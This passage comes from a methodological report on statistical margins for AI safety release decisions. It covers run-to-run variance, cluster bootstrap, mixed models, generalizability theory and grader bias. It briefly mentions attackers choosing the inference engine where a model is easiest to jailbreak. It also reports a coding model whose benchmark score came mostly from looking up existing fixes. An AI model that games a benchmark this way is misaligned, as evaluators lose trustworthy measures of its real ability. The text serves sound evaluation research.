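The long-run mean suits harms that add up, such as bad advice spread over millions of conversations, because good months offset bad ones. A hospital that installs one copy of a model doesn't benefit from this averaging, so it needs to know the rate in its own installation. The worst rate matters when an attacker can choose the conditions. For instance, anyone who downloads a model with public weights can run it on the inference engine where it is easiest to jailbreak. When the release rule sets a maximum pass rate on a test of dangerous capabilities, the worst rate is the highest one.

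Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites a definition of reliability, used by NIST, under which an item must perform as required "for a given time interval, under given conditions". The comment also recommends that evaluators report worst-case results alongside averages.

To make a claim about the worst rate, a tester has to run the benchmark under each listed condition and release the model only if it clears the margin under all of them. As with separate requirements, each test can use the full 5%. The claim covers only the listed conditions, and adding another will either lower the worst rate or leave it unchanged.

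### Five runs of the same 500 items

Suppose a developer runs a 500-item benchmark five times and the model scores 96%, 92%, 97%, 94% and 96%. The scores average 95%, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

At a 95% pass rate, the simple standard error of one run is 0.97 points, so a control chart would have limits of about 92.1% and 97.9%, and the run at 92% falls just outside them. If the true pass rate were fixed, random variation in the answers would produce this much scatter only about 0.2% of the time, so the rate has probably changed. Subtracting the most variance that random variation in the answers could explain gives a standard deviation for the true rate of at least √(2² − 0.97²), or about 1.7 points.

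The developer could calculate a one-sided 95% margin in three ways.

| Method | Calculation | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all 2,500 results | 1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05/2,500) | 0.7 points | 94.3% |
| Treat runs as the unit, for the long-run mean | 2.132 × 2/√5 | 1.9 points | 93.1% |
| Predict the next run | 2.132 × 2 × √(1 + 1/5) | 4.7 points | 90.3% |

The multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.132, a value from Student's t distribution, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. In the last row, the 1 under the root accounts for the next run's variation, and the 1/5 accounts for the uncertainty about the mean.

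With a release threshold of 93%, the developer would release the model if the target is the long-run mean and hold it back if the target is the next run. With a threshold of 94%, only the pooled margin would allow release, and that margin is too narrow for either target. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.89 points instead of the pooled 0.44, an inflation factor of about 2. A model whose long-run mean is exactly at the threshold would then have a 21% chance of release under the pooled margin.

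More runs narrow the margin for the long-run mean much more than the margin for the next run. With 100 runs and the same standard deviation, the first would be 0.3 points, but the second would still be 3.3. A developer who wants confidence about a particular month therefore gains little from more runs and has to make the service steadier.

The 4.7-point margin applies to the next run's score, which includes random variation in that run's answers. A margin for the underlying rate would be slightly smaller, at roughly 4.2 points or more. The 2-point estimate of the run scores' standard deviation is also uncertain. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for that standard deviation is 1.2 to 5.7 points.

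Both run-based margins assume that the five runs are a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the model. If the developer made all five on one inference engine, it can't tell from them how the pass rate would differ on another engine.

None of the three margins properly accounts for the choice of items, because all five runs use the same 500. The pooled calculation treats these 500 items as 2,500. For generalised accuracy, the choice of items could add a standard error of up to 0.97 points even if the items were unrelated, raising the standard error of the average from 0.89 to as much as 1.3 points. Shared prompts would increase it further.

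### Does a frozen model have one true pass rate?

Some people would object that a model with frozen weights has one fixed capability. On this view, engines, memory limits and tools affect only how well a tester measures that capability, so if the score changes from run to run, the tester should improve the measurement rather than redefine the target.

Part of Anthropic's experiment supports the objection. Under strict resource limits, the test system stopped some tasks when their memory use rose briefly, and 5.8% of tasks failed for technical reasons. Allowing three times the specified resources cut this to 2.1% without significantly changing the score. The failures were faults in the test, and reducing them made the measurement more dependable.

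Beyond that point, the explanation no longer works. When Anthropic removed the limits altogether, technical failures fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The extra memory let the model install large software packages and try solutions that had been impossible. Both scores can be correct because they measure performance with different amounts of memory.

Changing a model's tools can also change its pass rate. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful repairs on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark came from looking up the existing fix. When Cursor hid the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% with no change to its weights.

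For someone who wants to know whether the model can work out a repair itself, 87.1% is a faulty measurement. But suppose the tasks were break-ins to computer systems, and the developer would release the model only if it scored no higher than 80%. The developer would release the model based on the restricted score and hold it back based on the higher one. If the model is sold with internet access, the higher score is the relevant one, because a criminal would have that access too, and a model that finds a working attack online is as dangerous as one that invents it.

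Model weights can only pass a test item when run with particular software, instructions and tools, so the pass rate describes the whole system. If a developer keeps every part of that system the same, the objection holds and there is one rate to estimate, but the release decision then applies only to that system.

A defender of the objection could instead define capability as the best performance any setup could draw out of the weights. That figure is fixed, but for a dangerous capability it is the worst rate over all possible conditions. A tester can never be sure of having found the best setup, so a measured score is only a lower bound on the capability. The definition does not help with refusals either, because the risk to users depends on how the model behaves in ordinary use, however well it could behave in the best setup.

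### Trends and one-off changes

The run-based margins treat the runs as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Neither a trend nor a single lasting change fits that description.

Suppose the five scores in the example had arrived in the order 97%, 96%, 96%, 94% and 92%. The average, the standard deviation and all three margins would be the same, because none of the formulas uses the order. But a straight line fitted to these scores falls by 1.2 points per run and would reach about 87% by the tenth run, well below the lower bound of 90.3% for the next run. Five runs are too few to establish a trend, but a decline like this makes the calculated margin doubtful.

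A one-off change causes a different error. If a model scores 97% in three runs, receives an update and then scores 92% in two more, its average is again 95%, but no version of the model has that pass rate. Even the run-based lower bound for the mean, 92.4%, is above the updated model's score. The developer should discard the three earlier runs and test the updated model again. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) draws a similar distinction between temporary fluctuations in performance and silent updates, which can change a model's behaviour permanently.

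One-off changes can look like noise. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about its coding tool to three changes in March and April 2026. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, staff could hardly tell the complaints from normal variation, and internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Broader tests later showed that the instruction alone caused a 3% drop on one evaluation.

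Faults can also grow after a test. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 and initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic, the error affected 16% of requests in the worst hour of 31 August, according to InfoQ (2025). If every affected answer were unacceptable, a 95% pass rate would fall by only 0.8 points at first, too little to notice in a 500-item run, and by 15 points in the worst hour.

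A control chart helps to find these changes, but it is slow to detect small ones. On a 500-item benchmark with limits set for a 95% pass rate, a lasting drop to 94% would push only about 4% of runs below the lower limit, so the chart would typically need more than 20 runs to detect it. A CUSUM chart usually detects a small lasting shift sooner because it adds up successive deviations from the target.

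Chauvin and colleagues suggest that CUSUM charts might improve their own monitoring, which uses a simpler alarm. Every hour they send each endpoint the single letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to its first word or word fragment. They compare the latest 24 readings with the 24 before them, and report a change only if the difference is large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A limit of three standard deviations would produce about six false alarms a day across 189 endpoints if the readings were normally distributed. The monitoring would cost about $0.14 per endpoint per year at GPT-4.1 prices, so a developer could run it continuously and repeat the full safety benchmark whenever it raises an alarm.

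## Building a margin that covers the dependence

Suppose a model scores 97% on a benchmark with a release threshold of 95%. The 1,000 items come from 50 templates with 20 items each. Three graders marked every answer, and the developer ran the whole benchmark four times. The simple standard error depends only on the score and the number of items. A margin that keeps false acceptance near 5% also has to account for the templates, graders and repeated runs.

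### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap redraws whole clusters, rather than single items as the ordinary bootstrap does. With 50 templates, the tester draws 50 at random with replacement, takes all 20 results from each one drawn, and computes the pass rate. The tester repeats this several thousand times, and the standard deviation of the resulting pass rates is the standard error. The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which is for analysing evaluations, offers this method for repeated answers to one question and for items that share a passage.

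In an earlier example, a model passed every item from 40 templates and half the items from the other 10. Each time the bootstrap draws one of those 10, the pass rate falls by one percentage point. The number of such draws in 50 has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 2.8, so the standard error is 2.8 points. Miller's clustered formula gives the same figure, while the ordinary bootstrap would give about 0.95 points.

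The method needs no assumption about how strongly results within a template are correlated. It assumes that the tester knows which items belong to each cluster, that the clusters are independent, and that there are many of them. It cannot detect a weakness that all 50 templates share. Like the ordinary bootstrap, it gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score.

For questions grouped by scenario or passage, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* cites simulations by Jackson (2020) in which corrected clustered standard errors were more accurate than bootstrapping. Economists are keener on resampling, and MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, recommend routine use of another version, the wild cluster bootstrap. For a pass rate, the tester would assume that the true rate equals the threshold, calculate how far each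 template's total is from the total expected at that rate, and randomly flip the signs of these differences many times to see how often chance alone would produce a score as good as the real one. But flipping signs treats large deviations up and down as equally likely. With a threshold of 95%, a template's pass rate can be at most 5 points above the threshold but as much as 95 points below it, so the method is less convincing for strict safety thresholds.

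### Errors clustered in two directions

When each item combines a harmful request with an attack, the tester adds the variance clustered by request to the variance clustered by attack and subtracts the part they share, as in the earlier example. If a combination has several items, the shared part is the variance clustered by combination. The method assumes that two items are independent if they share neither a request nor an attack. In small samples, the subtraction can produce a negative variance. MacKinnon and colleagues mention leaving out the subtraction, which avoids this problem and widens the margin. They warn that the theory behind two-way clustering is less settled than the theory behind one-way clustering.

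The matching bootstrap comes from *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007). The tester arranges the results in a table with a row for each request and a column for each attack, resamples the rows and columns separately, and keeps the cells where the resampled rows and columns meet. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method of this general type can estimate the variance without bias. The pigeonhole bootstrap overestimates the variance, which is the safer error. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) shows that with two factors the estimate is at most about three times too large, and usually much less.

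For the earlier benchmark of 50 requests and 20 attacks, the true design effect was 9.7. Owen and Eckles's approximation gives about 11.7 for the pigeonhole bootstrap, which would make the margin 10% too wide and the false acceptance rate about 3.5%. An ordinary bootstrap would give a design effect of about 1. They calculate that an ordinary bootstrap could understate the variance due to differences between films in Netflix's ratings data by a factor of about 56,000.

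### Wider quantiles for few clusters

Like the earlier margin based on five runs, a margin based on few clusters needs a multiplier from Student's t distribution. The degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus one.

| Clusters, graders or runs | Multiplier for a 5% risk |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.314 |
| 3 | 2.920 |
| 4 | 2.353 |
| 5 | 2.132 |
| 10 | 1.833 |
| 20 | 1.729 |
| 50 | 1.677 |

These values are exact if the cluster averages are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. MacKinnon and colleagues consider them an improvement but find that they often leave the margin much too narrow. They reject any fixed safe minimum, such as 50 clusters, because 20 are enough in favourable cases and 200 are too few in unfavourable ones. In one simulation they cite, where half the observations belonged to a single cluster, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% was wrong almost half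 the time even with 201 clusters.

A tester can look for such a cluster by leaving out one template at a time and recomputing the score. If p̂₍c₎ is the pass rate without template c, the jackknife variance for C templates is

((C − 1)/C) · Σ (p̂₍c₎ − p̂)²

This corrects the clustered formula's usual underestimate when clusters are equal in size, and when they are unequal it also shows which template moves the score most. MacKinnon and colleagues report that tests based on it are generally more reliable than tests based on the standard clustered formula, sometimes much more so.

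### Mixed models

Clustering by grader is hardly practical with three graders, because the formula would have only three totals to work with. A mixed model describes every source of variation in one equation. For a pass/fail item it can take the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + t + d + g + u

where p is the chance that the answer passes. The term a is the model's general level, and the others are the effects of the template, the item, the grader and the run. These four are random effects, which means that the analyst treats each one as a draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates how widely it is spread.

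NIST AI 800-3 uses a model of this type, a generalised linear mixed model. Its random effects are the question difficulties, estimated from the answers of all 22 language models. To get a language model's generalised accuracy, the analyst averages its chance of passing over the estimated distribution of difficulty, so the result also covers questions that were never written. On simulated and real benchmarks, Keller and colleagues found that the mixed model's accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages.

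The narrower intervals described earlier get their extra precision from additional assumptions rather than extra data, and NIST claims that precision only for models that are "well specified". The equation above assumes that difficulty follows a normal curve and that the effects add up on the log-odds scale. A safety benchmark could easily violate both assumptions. If a model refuses almost everything but always complies with three particular attacks, the difficulties form two groups, and a normal curve fits neither. The narrower interval would then err in favour of release.

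Plotting the estimated difficulties may reveal such a mismatch, which a simple average would hide. But three graders provide too little data for a developer to judge whether grader leniency follows a normal curve.

Clustered standard errors allow any pattern of correlation within a cluster, while a mixed model with one random effect per template assumes that every pair of items from the same template is equally correlated and that this correlation is the same for all templates. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* shows that the two methods agree when these assumptions hold and can differ otherwise.

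Suppose that 5 templates supply 110 items each with a correlation of 0.5, and 45 templates supply 10 items each with a correlation of 0.05. The true design effect is about 31, because almost all pairs of related items are in the large templates. If the mixed model estimates a correlation near 0.095, the average over templates, it implies a design effect of about 7. The standard error is then too small by a factor of 2.1, and the false acceptance rate is 22%. The clustered formula targets the right value, but its estimate would be very rough because five templates dominate the benchmark.

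Mixed models can also fail without any visible sign. In the first version of a simulation for the same study, a model fitted to weakly clustered pass/fail data estimated both cluster variances as zero, so the analysis treated all items as independent. Leaving out the term for individual questions can instead make the standard error too large. In a comparison of six AI models on 1,497 questions, this omission raised the standard error of a difference from 1.30 to 1.57 points, because the analysis no longer accounted for all six having answered the same questions.

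Test items usually fall into dozens of template clusters, so the clustered formula is the better basis for a margin across templates, and a mixed model is a useful check. If the two methods disagree for no known reason, a developer with a high cost ratio should use the larger standard error. For graders and runs, a mixed model is often the only practical choice, and its variance estimates also help in planning the next evaluation.

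### The planning formula

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational tests, treats a score as an average over several factors, such as questions and examiners. Its planning formula divides each variance component by the number of levels that the score averages over. In a shortened version of the formula that Messing uses for language models,

Var(score) = σ²_item/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_grader/M + σ²_item×grader/(N·M) + σ²_repeat/(N·V·M·R)

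for N items, V wordings of the instructions, M graders and R repeated calls. The fourth component covers graders' disagreements about particular items. For an AI agent, Messing counts a different scaffold as a different wording.

Adding items reduces only the variance terms that are divided by N. Suppose a benchmark has 20,000 items from 1,000 templates, a 97% pass rate and a correlation of 0.2 within templates. The developer uses one grader and one run. Leniency has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across the population of graders, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.8 points. In squared percentage points, items and templates together contribute 0.07 to the variance, the grader 1.00 and the run 0.64. Doubling the number of items and templates would cut the total variance by 2%, while a second run would cut it by 19% and a second grader by 29%.

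The same reasoning shows how many items to make from each template. If creating a new template costs c times as much as adding an item to an existing one, the most precise benchmark for a given budget has √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) items per template, where ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same template. With c = 25 and ρ = 0.2, that is ten items.

Repeated calls usually give the least benefit for the money. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated marks for 120 short texts by language learners. It measures dependability, the share of the variance in marks that reflects real differences between texts when absolute levels matter.

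| Wordings × graders × repeats | Calls per text | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.91 |

The ranking depends on the variances that Kishore built into the simulation, and in practice these can be estimated poorly. With only three graders, the estimated variance between graders was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. That interval is too wide to predict reliably how much adding graders would help.

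When a developer compares two systems, a grader's general leniency cancels out, but any extra leniency towards one system remains in the difference. Messing's formula omits this extra leniency, which *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats as a separate variance component that only additional graders can reduce.

### Messing's budget experiments

Messing tested the planning formula on MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key, so it needed no graders. The pool had 200 questions and four acceptable wordings of the instructions. A pilot on 30 questions provided the variance estimates. Messing compared three ways to spend the same number of calls: asking each question three times with one wording, asking as many different questions as possible once each, and following the formula. Each method's error was the difference between its estimate and the accuracy according to the answer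 key, measured over 1,000 simulated evaluations per setting.

Asking every question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as following the formula. At the two smallest budgets, its 95% intervals covered the true value only 91% and 93% of the time, while the formula's intervals covered it at least 97% of the time at every budget. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so following the formula meant adding new questions first and new wordings only after the 200 questions ran out. After that point, the one-wording method's error stopped falling because there were no questions left to add, and at large budgets the formula's error was about half as large.

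The experiment is good evidence against repeating calls. It is weaker evidence for adding wordings, which were compared with adding items only while unused questions remained, and helped less. The result also depends on which wordings count as acceptable. Messing excluded a fifth wording because it did not tell the model to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off as a result. If the cut-off responses had been counted as wrong, the share of variance due to wording would have risen from about 3% to 70%.

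The advice changes when graders are involved. On the 141 safety items from AILuminate, using three wordings and three graders instead of one of each is projected to cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Based on the variance shares reported earlier, using nine times as many items instead would cut it by no more than about 22%. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats, at 120 times the original cost, would add only another 5%.

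Scaffolds can matter just as much for agents. In 22,198 Terminal-Bench 2.0 trials of 17 models, Messing estimated that the effect of the scaffold varied from model to model with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals, based on reruns of the same tasks, did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing included the variation between tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

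### Is the panel a sample or the standard?

Dividing the grader variance by the number of graders assumes that they are a random sample from a larger population of suitable graders. A developer may instead define an acceptable answer as one that a particular panel accepts. Zhu and colleagues cover both cases with a correction. If the score uses K graders from a panel of K_tot, the grader term is

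(σ²_grader/K) · (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

which falls to zero when the whole panel marks the answers. Messing's formula always includes variance for graders outside the panel. When Messing's simulations fixed the panel and treated its average as the true value, nominal 95% intervals contained that value 99% to 100% of the time. Such a margin is wider than necessary for a claim about the panel. For a claim about whether the answers are really safe, the extra width is justified.

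### One decision worked through

The model that scored 97% can now go through the rule step by step. A correlation of 0.2 within templates gives a design effect of 4.8. The graders' leniency has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the true pass rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. In squared percentage points, the variance of the score is

0.291 × 4.8 + 1²/3 + 0.8²/4 = 1.397 + 0.333 + 0.160 = 1.890

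where 0.291 is the square of the simple standard error. This keeps the item term at its value for a single run, which is slightly too cautious, because four runs average out some of the randomness in the answers.

| What the margin covers | Standard error | Multiplier | Margin | Lower bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent items | 0.54 | 1.645 | 0.89 | 96.1% | Release |
| Shared templates | 1.18 | 1.645 | 1.94 | 95.06% | Release |
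| Templates, graders and runs | 1.37 | 1.645 | 2.26 | 94.7% | Hold back |
| The same, with the multiplier for three graders | 1.37 | 2.920 | 4.01 | 93.0% | Hold back |

The score is the same in each case, so the verdict depends only on which sources of variation the developer includes in the margin. If the three graders are the standard, their term drops out, the margin is 2.05 points, and the model misses the threshold by 0.05 points.

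The last row is probably too strict because it treats the whole standard error as if it came from three observations, when most of it comes from 50 templates. Satterthwaite's approximation weights the degrees of freedom by each source's contribution to the variance. Here it gives about 34 degrees of freedom, which means a multiplier of 1.69 and a margin of 2.32 points.

However, that smaller correction relies on the estimate of 1 point for the graders. If the true standard deviation of leniency were 3 points, the margin should be 3.5 points, but three randomly chosen graders would still show a spread of 1 point or less about 10% of the time. A developer with only three graders can't rule out the larger value from their marks, so the choice between 2.3 and 4.0 points depends on what is known about graders from other evaluations.

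The result in the second row is also less secure than it looks, because all these standard errors use the observed 97%. Computing the item variance at the 95% threshold instead, the remedy described earlier for high scores, raises the margin for shared templates alone to 2.48 points, which is enough for the model to fail. The margin for all three sources becomes 2.74 points.

### What a wider margin costs

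Each wider margin also holds back more good models. The table shows the chance of release if the variances are as stated and the scores are roughly normal. The percentages in the headings are the scores each rule requires.

| True pass rate | Simple margin (96.0%) | All sources, from the score (97.2%) | All sources, from the threshold (97.7%) | Multiplier for three graders (98.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
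| 95% | 27% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| 97% | 76% | 44% | 30% | 17% |
| 98% | 95% | 75% | 59% | 40% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 97% | 90% | 76% |

Only the third rule gives the intended 5% at the threshold. But it holds back 41% of models with a true pass rate of 98%, compared with 5% under the simple margin. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the developer accepts the cost ratio of 19 implied by k = 1.645.

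A developer can recover much of the lost precision by improving the benchmark. The planning formula shows how each improvement would change the 2.26-point margin.

| Change | Margin |
|---|---|
| Eight runs instead of four | 2.21 points |
| 2,000 items from the same 50 templates | 2.19 points |
| Six graders instead of three | 2.16 points |
| 1,000 items from 100 templates | 1.88 points |
| 2,000 items from 100 templates | 1.80 points |

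Templates contribute over 60% of the variance here, so writing 50 more is the only single change in the table that brings the margin below 2 points, even if the number of items stays the same. The developer has to decide to do this before seeing the score, because adding templates only after a failure gives the model a second attempt at the threshold.

### Variation that the evaluation held constant

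All these methods estimate a variance by comparing results obtained under different conditions, so none of them can solve the earlier problem of a single grader or writer, or the similar problem of a single inference engine or set of instructions. Any constant error from such a source is present in every cluster bootstrap resample, and a mixed model absorbs it into the estimate of the AI model's overall performance. The reported standard error is no larger than it would be if the source of error did not exist.

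Using several levels does not help if they all err in the same direction. In Kishore's simulation, all the artificial graders favoured long texts, by 0.23 points on a scale of 0 to 5 for each standard deviation of length. The dependability figures counted this preference as a real difference between texts. The artificial marks also correlated highly with human marks, at 0.88. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between artificial and human marks with the length of each text.

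Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference for correcting a shared bias with trusted labels. This method takes the average difference between human and grader verdicts on a random subset of answers and adds it to the grader's average score. If the humans and the grader disagree on 2% of answers, 600 human labels give this correction a standard error of about 0.6 points. The three graders contribute as much uncertainty in the worked decision, but the correction also removes any bias they share, to the extent that the human verdicts are right.

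For conditions that nobody varied, a developer can at least calculate how much additional variation would change the verdict. If the model had scored 98%, the margin for all three sources would be 1.97 points and the lower bound would be 96.0%, above the 95% threshold. An omitted source with a standard deviation of 1.4 points would lower the bound to 95%. Pape and colleagues found a gap in jailbreak results between inference engines that was several times as large, so a developer who tested on only one engine could not rule out an omitted source of 1.4 points.
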